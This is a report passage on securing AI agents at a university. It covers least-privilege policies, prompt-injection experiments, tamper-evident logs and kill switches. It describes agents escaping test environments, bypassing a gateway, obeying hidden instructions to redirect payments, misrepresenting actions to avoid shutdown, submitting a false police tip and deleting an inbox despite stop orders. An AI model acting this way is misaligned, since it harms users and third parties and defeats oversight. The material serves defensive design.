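Even a correctly configured limit can fail. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the software that guarded its only exit. A limit can also be too coarse, as when an agent that needs only a few sites is given general internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers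 had deliberately given it access.

The university can check its own setting for the refund agent fairly easily. Before launch and after every change, someone tries to reach an outside address from the machine where the agent runs and confirms that the attempt fails.

### How the platform decides on a request

The policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and an enforcement point carries out the decision. When the refund agent requests a £140 payment, the tool gateway acts as the enforcement point.

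1. The agent sends the request to the gateway with the token that names the agent and the user.
2. The gateway holds the request and passes the two names, the action, the amount and the payee to the decision point.
3. The decision point finds the agent's policy, looks up the facts it needs, such as the original payment and today's total, and returns "allow" or "refuse" with a reason.
4. The gateway either forwards the payment to the finance system or returns the refusal to the agent.

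With this division, the university can keep its policies in one place and apply them at the tool gateway, the document store and the mail server. But a decision point is useless if the agent can act without consulting it. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent programs and left the programs' built-in file, web and command-line tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep the passwords for other systems at the gateway, so that an agent that bypasses it lacks the passwords to log in.

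Under default deny, the decision point refuses any action that no policy permits. In Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "the default situation is lack of access". The alternative is to list forbidden actions, but whoever writes the list would have to foresee every harmful thing an agent might try. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* notes that coding agents routinely inherit the files, credentials and network access of whoever installs them, which is the reverse of default deny.

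The policy for the refund agent might read as follows.

```text
POLICY FOR refund-agent, version 7
Owner: student finance office
Refuse anything that is not listed here.

ALLOW read payments
  only for the student named in the task
  only date, amount, purpose and earlier refunds

ALLOW pay refund
  if the amount is £200 or less
  and no more than the original payment minus earlier refunds
  and the money goes to the account that made the payment
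  and today's refunds, including this one, total £3,000 or less
  and it is between 08:00 and 18:00 on a working day

ALLOW send email
  only to the student named in the task
  only with an approved refund template

NETWORK
  tool gateway and model gateway only
```

The £140 refund for the cancelled field trip meets every condition. A refund of £240 fails on the amount. If text in an attachment causes the model to use a different bank account, the payment fails on the payee. A second refund of £140 for the same trip fails because nothing is left of the original payment to refund. That condition also blocks a refund to a student who never paid for the trip, which a £200 limit alone would allow. If the agent tries to delete a payment record, the decision point has no rule for that action, so it refuses.

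The platform has to check an agent's permission on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access when it starts and then relies on stored "allow" decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps calling sensitive account functions because nothing checks its permission again. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

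Checking each time should add little delay. In Kodathala's tests, a decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds when the gateway evaluated the policy locally, while a call to the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. A remote decision point takes longer, but probably still far less time than the model.

Default deny leaves open how much of a request the decision point should see, an issue Oswal and Cadeddu call disclosure. The decision point needs some of the request's contents to judge it, but sending more fields than necessary causes no extra refusals that would alert an administrator. To judge a refund, for example, it needs the amount and the payee, but not the medical letter a student attached to explain an absence.

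### The intersection rule

The refund agent's own policy is only one of three limits on a request. The user who asked has certain rights, and the task at hand needs only a small part of what the agent can do. The platform should permit only what all three allow:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's scope ∩ task's scope

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) defines the authority of an agent in a chain as the intersection (∩) of the permissions of everyone along the chain, meaning the permissions they all share, excluding any that have expired. An agent at the end of a long chain can therefore never do more than the chain's most restricted member.

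Suppose that a finance clerk can see 12,000 student accounts and asks the refund agent to repay £140 to one student.

| | Clerk's rights | Agent's scope | Task's scope | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 12,000 students | All 30,000 students | Student 48213 | Student 48213 |
| Data | Payments, addresses, bursaries | Payments | The field-trip payment | The field-trip payment |
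| Refund | Up to £1,000 | Up to £200 | Up to £140 | Up to £140 |
| Time | While employed | Working hours | The next 15 minutes | The next 15 minutes, in working hours |

If the task's scope didn't limit its access, the agent could read the payments of all 12,000 students and refund any of them up to £200. A hidden instruction in one attachment could then affect thousands of students unrelated to the request.

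The task's scope is the narrowest on every line of this table, but the clerk's rights and the agent's scope still matter when the task's scope is wrong. Suppose manipulated text changes the task to "refund £900 to student 70551", and that student is not among the clerk's 12,000. The platform refuses for two independent reasons, because the clerk has no rights to that account and the amount is outside the agent's scope.

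The intersection rule, applied literally, would block every refund that students request themselves, because students have no right to pay out university money. The university has to define a smaller right for them, such as "may claim back their own payments", and use that as the user's term in the intersection.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the platform checks only the agent's scope and the task's scope, and not the user's rights. A student asks the refund agent for the payment history of another student, number 51007. The task is to read that history and the agent's scope covers every student, so the agent hands it over without exceeding its own permissions. If the platform also checks the user's rights, the request fails, because the student may read only their own account.

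Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. In Tallam's account, a program misuses its authority on behalf of a caller who has less, because the program does not distinguish its authority to act from the caller's choice of what to act on.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes the example of a procurement agent, whose misleading log entries were discussed earlier. The organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviewed its permissions only at first deployment. An attacker could therefore use carefully worded requests to make it approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. If the platform had limited each request to the rights of the person behind it, a request to approve a payment would have failed when that person lacked the right to approve it.

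Kodathala's experiments support including the user's identity in access rules. In nine attack scenarios from the Agents of Chaos study, a gateway that checked both the user's identity and the details of each action blocked every attack. A version that checked only the details blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the agent's owner and used a tool the owner legitimately needs. Without knowing who was asking, the gateway could only allow that tool to everyone or to no one. Kodathala built the reduced version for this comparison, so the result shows what the identity check contributes and does not rank commercial products.

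The user's rights help only when the platform sees the attacker and the user as different people. If a clerk opens a request whose attachment contains a hidden instruction, the agent acts on that instruction with the clerk's rights. Kodathala acknowledges this limit. The attacker in the procurement scenario might also succeed if the compromised tool fed its text to the agent while a procurement manager was using the agent. Only the agent's scope and the task's scope then limit the damage.

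### Actions that nobody listed in advance

Someone still has to define the agent's scope and the task's scope without knowing which actions the agent will attempt. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the model, which can carry out so many different functions that it in effect represents all possible programs at once. Developers usually respond by giving an agent all its tools for every task.

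Institutions also cannot rely on the model to use only the privileges it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty of writing one policy for different tasks. Sending email is legitimate if the task is "email Alice an update", but dangerous if the task is "summarise my unread emails", because one of those emails may contain an attacker's instructions. A policy broad enough for both tasks lets the attack through, and a policy written for either task is too narrow for the other.

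An institution can scope its agents partly by writing its own list of actions. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a supplier can't write this list because it doesn't know what tools its customers will connect. In their system, customers define actions such as "refund an order". Because definitions change, the system keeps every version and links each logged decision to the version that applied.

Operators can then use refused attempts to find actions missing from the list. Suppose the refund agent tries to issue a credit note, an action nobody has defined. The platform refuses, records the attempt and shows it to an operator, who can define the action and write a rule for it. Oswal and Cadeddu keep one record for each type of action, because a refused agent may retry until it fills the log. They also store only parameter names, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

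This method needs a person to ask why the agent made each attempt. Issuing a credit note may be part of the agent's job, but exporting the student database probably isn't, even if the agent tries it a hundred times. If operators approved whatever agents tried most often, an attacker could gain a permission by making an agent repeat the same request.

Task-specific permissions are the more ambitious approach. In Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

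1. The first policy lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The agent needs more tools, so the model proposes a wider policy, which requires approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes that messages may go only to that name, and this narrower policy takes effect automatically.
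4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model that writes policies, it may propose adding the email tool. That would widen the policy, so it again requires approval.

A conventional program called a solver checks whether a new policy is wider than the old one, meaning that it allows at least one call the old one refused. Attackers cannot change its answer through persuasion. In tests, only 6% of changes widened the policy, so people would have few to approve, although they may still approve some that they should reject.

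The first policy is weaker because it depends on how the task is worded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can ask for more than the user intended. The refund agent largely avoids this problem because its request form names the student and the payment, so ordinary software can fill in the task's scope without a model. The drafting assistant is harder to scope, since "help me prepare for Thursday's exam board" could involve almost any document the lecturer can open.

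Some agents don't fit this approach. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points to those that operate a browser, computer or phone. A click at a certain place on a screen has no amount or payee that a gateway can check, so the university would have to restrict the account and the websites instead.

### What restricting privileges costs

Several experiments measure how well these restrictions work and how many legitimate tasks they prevent. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads while doing simulated office and banking tasks. The benchmark counts how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

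| Experiment | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Alhindi, AgentDojo banking and Slack | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% without attacks, 46% → 43% under attack |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Shi and colleagues, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| Kodathala, AgentDojo banking | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% without attacks |

Alhindi's experiment isolates the effect of permissions most clearly. It ran an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and gave it access either to every function or only to those the task needed. The model saw the same list of functions in both cases, so a fooled model could still try a forbidden one. It did so 2,095 times during the attacks, and the kernel refused every attempt. In a harsher test, a script took the model's place and made every call the attacker wanted. The restrictions still stopped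 181 of the 248 attacks that succeeded without them.

The fall in completed tasks from 68% to 58% was not statistically significant. But there were only 37 tasks without an attack, each run three times, so a real drop of that size could easily have gone undetected. The permissions were also close to ideal, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's solution to each task. Someone writing a scope before seeing the tasks would probably grant more permissions.

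Every attack that succeeded against the restricted agent used only functions the agent needed for its task. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. Alhindi's permissions limited which functions the agent could call, but not the parameters it could pass to them. The refund policy's condition that money return to the original account is meant to prevent this attack.

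Progent does check parameters, which may explain part of its better result. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that removes tools before the task starts. It stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work because it had to allow or remove each tool completely. Their main figures come from a configuration that automatically approved every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, no attacks succeeded.

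Kodathala's result shows that a restriction can block legitimate work even when there is little security to gain. The two models tested, both from 2026, already resisted all the attacks in 20 trials each. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees, so it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one, which reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%. But the models also attempted seven calls that would have served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all of them.

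It would be unwise to drop restrictions for newer models, because a model's resistance to one set of attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Gemini 3 Flash was one of Kodathala's two models. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) also tested it, using different tools and 500 attack cases per model. In one of the two modes tested, attacks on agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

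Attack counts also become less informative once defences do well. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with Progent under matched conditions, and no attack succeeded against either. Attacks can fail because the defence refuses dangerous calls, or because the model never makes them, in which case the defence might still allow such a call later.

Sharma and colleagues therefore test the defence directly. At each step of a task they offer it calls that the task doesn't need and record which ones it would allow. They weight each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or a third party:

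leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

Suppose the test offers one unneeded read and one unneeded payment. A defence that allows only the read has a leakage of 1/28, or about 0.04, while one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/28, or about 0.96. These scores depend on the chosen weights. Sharma and colleagues also count how many necessary calls get through, because a defence could reach zero leakage by refusing every call.

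In a test of five defences on AgentDojo, two differed in leakage by less than 0.009, but the one with slightly less leakage completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, so tighter security did not have to reduce the work done. An institution that buys such a product should ask how many attacks it stops, how many unneeded calls it allows and how many ordinary tasks are completed with it in place.

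### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A refund can meet every condition in the policy and still be a mistake. Suppose the student who wants £140 has also made a formal complaint about the field trip, and the finance office wants a manager to handle such cases because a payment could look like an admission of fault. The amount, payee and time all meet the policy, so the gateway pays. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) use a similar example of a refund that was within the agent's limit but needed a manager's decision or fell in a period when the business had suspended refunds. They argue that authorisation covers what an agent may access, and that a separate layer should judge whether the action ought to happen now.

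The AgentBound system combines three sources of rules: the permissions delegated to the agent, the owner's instructions about its behaviour, and a description of what the action does to the target system. Each source can permit an action, deny it or send it for review, and the most restrictive decision applies. A manager's approval can satisfy a review, but it can't override a denial.

An ordinary policy could also cover much of this. The university could add the line "refer to a manager if the student has an open complaint", provided the decision point can look up complaints. The objection is therefore strongest where the relevant fact isn't in any system. If the student mentioned the complaint only in a phone call, neither AgentBound nor the refund policy would account for it.

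A series of permitted actions can also amount to a forbidden one. Tallam's example is an agent that reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside the organisation. Each action may be acceptable separately, so a decision point that checks each request in isolation will allow both. To prevent the combination, it needs a record of what the agent has read during the session.

With several agents, the steps of an attack may be spread across different scopes. Alhindi built a team of five agents to process suppliers' invoices. The agent that read email could not access the bank, and the coordinator, which could change suppliers' bank details, could not read email. Alhindi then sent an invoice with a hidden note asking for a supplier's bank account to be changed. Each agent acted within its scope, but in 23 of 40 runs they passed the note along to the coordinator, and in seven the coordinator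 changed the account.

Alhindi had predicted the attack's path before the test by mapping which agents could pass text to which others. Replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier stopped the attack in all 40 runs. This replacement works because the team needs only those fields. The refund agent has to read a student's free-text explanation, which an attacker could write, so the university depends on the limits on amount and payee to contain any attack that gets through.

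## Logging what agents did in a form others can check

A permitted refund can still be wrong, so the university also needs a way to reconstruct what happened. Suppose a student says in March that the £140 refund from December never arrived, while the finance office says the agent paid it. The university's log supports the finance office, but the student has little reason to trust it because the university wrote it, stores it and chooses which parts to show. Oswal and Cadeddu consider ordinary logs like this adequate for debugging but not for a dispute.

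### Traces, monitoring and evidence

The word "logging" covers several kinds of record, which serve different readers.

| Record | Main readers | Use | Weakness in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging trace | Developers | Finding out why a task failed | Developers can edit it, keep only a sample of tasks, or delete it after a few days |
| Live monitoring | Operators on duty | Catching a harmful action as it happens | It may keep nothing except the alerts |
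| Audit log | Auditors and investigators | Reconstructing any task months later | Readers have to trust whoever stores it |
| Externally verifiable record | Outsiders, such as a regulator or a student's lawyer | Checking that nobody has changed the entries since | It can't show that an entry was true in the first place |

A team that keeps traces of one task in ten will still find most recurring faults, but it will have no trace of nine in ten of the refunds its agents issue. An audit log therefore has to cover every task, even if it records much less detail about each one than a trace does.

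Live monitoring can prevent harm, which a stored record cannot. Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over stored transcripts of recent tests and found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. Because a live monitor detects only what its designers anticipated, stored records are useful for investigating problems discovered later.

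### An entry for one refund

An auditor who looks up the £140 refund might see this:

```json
{
  "entry": 48112,
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:02:14Z",
  "run": "refund-7f3a",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "user": "student-48213",
  "accountable_owner": "student finance office",
  "model_version": "supplier-model-2026-11",
  "prompt_version": "refund-prompt-31",
  "action": "pay refund",
  "parameters": {
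    "amount_gbp": 140,
    "original_payment": "field-trip-0917",
    "payee": "account that made the payment"
  },
  "decision": "allow",
  "policy_version": 7,
  "result": "paid, finance reference F-20931"
}
```

An auditor can use the agent, user, owner and run fields to attribute the action. The three version fields help explain a change in behaviour. For example, if wrong refunds begin on 1 December, the auditor can check whether the supplier replaced the model that day, the refund team edited the prompt, or the finance office changed the policy.

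The tool gateway should write the log entry from what it observes. It should take the result from the finance system's reply, because a model can report that a payment went through when it didn't.

The log would store this record as two entries with the same run number, because nobody may edit an entry once it is in the log. The gateway writes the decision before the payment and the result after it. If the gateway crashes in between, the log contains an allowed payment without a result, and an investigator knows to check the finance system. If the gateway wrote only one entry at the end, the same crash could leave a payment with no record. Refused requests need entries too, because a series of refused £240 refunds could be the first sign of an attack.

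Choosing the fields carefully matters because old entries keep their format permanently. To distinguish their platform's own agents from customers' agents, Oswal and Cadeddu kept an existing type of principal in the permanent record and put the distinction in a separate field, rather than adding a new type. They also note that one agent may have different names in the database, the log and the policy, so investigators need a fixed mapping between these names to follow the agent through an incident.

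### Linking entries with hashes

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect whether someone has changed or removed an entry. Log software usually makes this possible by chaining the entries together with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different value, and finding two texts with the same value should be practically impossible.

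1. It writes the entry in a standard form, with the fields always in the same order, so that the same entry always produces the same hash.
2. It joins the entry to the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value instead.
3. It hashes the combined text and stores the result next to the entry.

In symbols, with H as the hash function:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

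Here are three entries with invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the payments of student 48213 | 0000 | 9c1e |
| 2 | Gateway allows a refund of £140 | 9c1e | 4b70 |
| 3 | Finance system pays £140 | 4b70 | e2d8 |

Suppose someone changes £140 to £40 in entry 2. A checker who recomputes that entry's hash gets, say, 71fa instead of 4b70, and knows the entry has changed. The forger could replace 4b70 with 71fa, but then entry 3's hash would no longer match, because it depends on 4b70. The forger would have to recompute the hash of every later entry as well.

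A forger who alters a log entry can recompute the hashes to match, because hashing requires no secret and a computer can process a million entries in seconds. Digital signatures make this harder. The log software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, a forger can still recompute the hashes but cannot produce valid signatures for them. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each customer has its own signing key inside a key-management service. The log software can request a signature from the service but cannot copy the key, and a background program regularly rechecks the signatures and the links between entries.

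Oswal and Cadeddu emphasize most where the entries are checked. Their customers can export a package of entries and check it with an independent program, without using the vendor's systems. Otherwise the vendor would be answering questions about its own conduct. In the dispute over the missing refund, the student's representative should be able to run the check on their own computer.

The student shouldn't see thousands of other students' entries, though, and it is awkward to prove that a single entry belongs to a simple chain. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting values in pairs, repeating this until one value remains. To prove that the student's entry is in the tree, the university shows that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. For 1.6 million entries, that is 21 hashes, and they reveal nothing useful about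 anybody else. Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging websites' security certificates, uses Merkle trees.

### Gaps that hashes and signatures leave

| Event | Do the chain and signatures reveal it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, removes or reorders entries in the middle | Yes | None needed |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | No | Regularly give an outsider the latest entry number and hash |
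| The gateway never recorded an action, or recorded it wrongly | No | Compare the log with the other system's records |
| An operator with the signing key rewrites entries and signs them again | Only to someone who holds an older copy | Keep copies outside the operator's control |
| The university hands over only part of the log | Not if the part is continuous | State which period the export covers and whether it is complete |

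Someone can cut entries off the end of a log (truncation) without being noticed, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If the university sends the latest entry number and hash to its external auditor every hour, the auditor can detect any later cut that removes that entry. Entries written since the last message could still be removed undetected. The message is a few dozen characters long and contains no personal data, so the university can easily send it more often.

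Cryptography cannot reveal an action that was never logged. The university can find missing entries only by comparing the log with an independent record. If the finance system shows 19 refunds for a day and the log contains 17 allowed payments, the gateway may have failed to record two payments, or the agent may have bypassed it. The comparison can also expose false entries, such as wrong amounts, which a chain preserves in the same way as correct ones.

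Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite history and sign it again. The chain would not prevent this, and would provide evidence of it only to people who had kept an earlier export. An institution can make the forgery harder by giving the two kinds of access to different people. That doesn't help the student with the missing refund, who suspects the university itself, so someone outside the university needs to hold at least one copy of the hashes.

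Incomplete exports are an easier mistake to make. Every entry in an export can pass the check even if the export leaves out the week that matters. Oswal and Cadeddu say their own software had this problem at first. They now insist that every export include the period it covers, and that its completeness field be set to "false" whenever the software cannot determine whether the export is complete.

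### Keeping agents away from their own log

An agent can add false entries to its log if it has write access and remove true ones if it has delete access. It might do so by mistake, because an attacker planted an instruction, or to hide what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. Hashes offer little protection when the agent writes the entries itself, because a hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones.

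Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the four security incidents described earlier. Investigators can rely on such a finding only if the model could not have altered the record they examined.

For the refund agent, the tool gateway should hold the only credential that can add log entries, and the storage system should block all changes and deletions until the retention period ends. The agent has no reason to read the log, which contains other students' data. If it could see which requests had triggered alerts, it could use that information to avoid triggering them.

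The agent still influences the log's contents because it chooses the parameters of its requests. An attacker could get the agent to submit a payment reference that looks like a separate log entry, or one that contains instructions for an AI model that later reviews the log. The gateway should therefore store parameters strictly as data, and any model that reads them should have no power to act on their contents.

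Software that maintains the log needs similar limits. Oswal and Cadeddu's platform runs agents of its own, including one that sends evidence to customers' security-monitoring systems. These agents use the same identities, permission checks, kill switch and log as the customers' agents, and have no privileged way to bypass them. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that this does not prove the controls correct, since applying a flawed mechanism to the platform's own agents does not fix it.

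### Volume and privacy

If the university's agents together complete 600 tasks a day and each task produces 15 events, such as model calls, tool requests, decisions and results, there will be 9,000 events a day and 1.62 million in 180 days. A 2 KB event has room for the fields in the sample entry. A 50 KB event could also hold the full prompt, the documents the model read and its reply.

| Size of an event | Per day | Over 180 days |
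|---|---|---|
| 2 KB | 18 MB | 3.24 GB |
| 50 KB | 450 MB | 81 GB |

Even the larger log would fit on an ordinary laptop, so storage costs are a weak reason for keeping less, and privacy is a much better one. Full content from the refund agent includes bank details, students' medical letters and complaints about staff. The drafting assistant's full content could include unpublished exam papers. The log would copy all this material outside the systems whose access rules protect the originals, and anyone investigating a fault could read it.

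The university could instead record the names of fields without their values, as Oswal and Cadeddu do for undefined actions. Their database table has no column for values, so nobody can store one by accident. This would remove too much detail for ordinary refunds, because the entry would show that the agent sent an "amount" and a "payee", but the auditor couldn't tell whether the amount was £140 or £1,400.

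Logging full content also makes some investigations possible. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its security incidents, so it could edit one to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and see what the model did next. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Such experiments are useful because a model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of its motives. It can leave out what determined an action or offer a justification produced afterwards.

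A sensible compromise is to decide field by field what to log. The refund log could keep the amount, payment number, decision and result, since most disputes will be about those. It could record only the presence of the student's free-text explanation, not its content. It could store a hash of any attachment, so that an investigator who later obtains the document from the student can confirm that the agent read the same version.

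However, hashes can reveal short values. A British bank account number has eight digits, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a long random value to the text before hashing it and keeps that value out of the log.

The same technique resolves a conflict between tamper evidence and deletion. If personal data sits inside a chained entry, deleting it breaks the chain and looks like tampering. The university can keep the content and its random value in a separate store and put only the hash in the log. It can then delete both when required, and the chain remains valid. When the university removes whole entries at the end of the retention period, it signs the hash of the last entry removed, which gives future checkers a new starting point.

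### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

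The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatically generated logs that they control. Article 19 covers the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

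Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a 180-day retention period would be slightly too short. The articles do not require hash chains or signatures, and an ordinary log that the deployer could edit might satisfy them.

Most of the university's 40 applications would probably fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in exams. That would include a tool that ranked applicants, but not a refund agent or a chatbot that only answers questions about admissions. The Act would apply to a British university mainly when the university uses a system's output in the EU and this affects people there.

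The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, which include education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An institution should confirm both dates in the current consolidated text of the Act before planning around them.

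### Logs that nobody checked

Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier meant to check the log in their own system checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. At the university's volume, 450,000 entries would have gone unchecked. They found the same fault elsewhere, including a catalogue of alerts that no program was evaluating. In each case the status depended on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces no errors. Oswal and Cadeddu have no commercial reason to exaggerate their own system's failures, so their account is fairly credible, though they don't say whether any tampering went unnoticed.

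The remedy is to have the verifier send a daily message such as "9,014 entries checked, latest entry 48112". A disconnected verifier would report zero or send nothing, so the fault would show within a day. The university could also alter an entry in a test copy of the log every month and confirm that the alarm goes off.

A log can also be accurate and complete without anyone reading the entry that matters. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the case. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved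 Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that in this case the spam filter limited the impact, not anything Anthropic had built.

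Anthropic's stored transcript contained the model's exact words, so Anthropic had the evidence all along. Novaknown reports that the tip surfaced in a review of old transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk tests last. That order was reasonable, but the "lower-risk" label reflected Anthropic's expectations of the test rather than the model's behavior in it. The automated process that had produced the tip kept running until the day Anthropic found the tip. Novaknown also cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 19 incomplete visa applications through a US government form in August. If Anthropic had read the July transcript earlier, it might have restricted form submissions before then.

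Searches of such records can miss serious incidents. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for signs that models had reached outside systems. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts, including one from January that recorded a fourth break-in. Anthropic found that transcript only in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for web addresses and other signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

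Smaller institutions could run a simple check based on the first stage of that search. A program that listed every form an agent submitted to an outside website would probably have brought the false tip to someone's attention within a day, without anyone reading whole transcripts.

Reading all 600 of the university's daily tasks would take 20 hours at two minutes per task. Automatic checks can search every entry for known warning signs, such as a payment without an allowed decision or a request to an unfamiliar address. A person can also read 20 randomly chosen tasks in 40 minutes. If 1% of tasks contain a fault, a day's sample has about an 18% chance of including at least one faulty task, and the chance rises to 98% over 20 working days. But a single bad action in a day has only a 3% chance of being sampled, so the university has to rely mainly on the automatic checks to find a case like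 the false tip.

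## Kill switches and the withdrawal of authority

A kill switch lets an authorised operator halt an agent immediately and withdraw its permissions. If the log shows that the refund agent made a payment it should not have, the operator can use the switch to stop it before it makes another. Typing an order to the agent is a much weaker control, as a safety researcher at Meta discovered in February 2026.

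Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her inbox without asking. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her as saying that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. *Meta's AI Safety Director Couldn't Stop a Rogue Agent*, a less authoritative source, quotes three orders she sent from the phone, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", and reports that she lost 200 emails.

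The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the loss of Yue's original instruction to ask first to context compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, and in this case the summary left it out. Yue had tested the agent on a small practice inbox, and her real one was much larger.

Compaction explains why the agent started without asking, but probably not why it continued after three new orders. The software may have held Yue's messages back until the current batch of steps finished, or the model may have read them and carried on with its task. Either way, the orders were only text input to the model, and closing the program worked because it didn't depend on how the model interpreted that input. Yue might also have been able to use her phone to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox, if the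 agent had its own credential.

### Kinds of stop

People use "kill switch" for several interventions that have different effects.

| Intervention | Effect on the refund agent | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model | The model receives a message telling it to stop | Everything, if the model doesn't comply |
| Halting the process | The running program ends | Payments already sent, and copies on other machines |
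| Blocking the next action | The tool gateway refuses every request | The model's own running costs, and any action that bypasses the gateway |
| Revoking credentials | The agent can no longer prove its identity or authority | Access to systems that don't check for revocation |
| Pausing | The agent waits, with its work so far intact | Its permissions, which it can use again once someone resumes it |
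| Undoing effects | Staff recover money or restore records | The agent itself, unless someone has also stopped it |

Halting the refund agent's process may stop it for only a few seconds, because the software that manages a cluster of machines usually restarts programs that end unexpectedly. To keep the agent stopped, the operator also has to configure the cluster to run no copies of it.

Revocation can be slow. A system that receives a signed token can usually check it without contacting the sign-in service. If an operator revokes a token at 10:01 and it expires at 10:05, the system may accept it for four more minutes. To prevent this, the system has to check every token with the sign-in service or keep a current list of revoked ones. A fixed API key may have no expiry time, so someone has to replace it and then update every application that uses it.

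Oswal and Cadeddu revoke an agent's certificate by not renewing it, which takes minutes. For a faster stop, they rely on a kill switch that is checked on every request. The check has to be very quick because it delays every agent action. They add that operators hesitate to use a slow switch.

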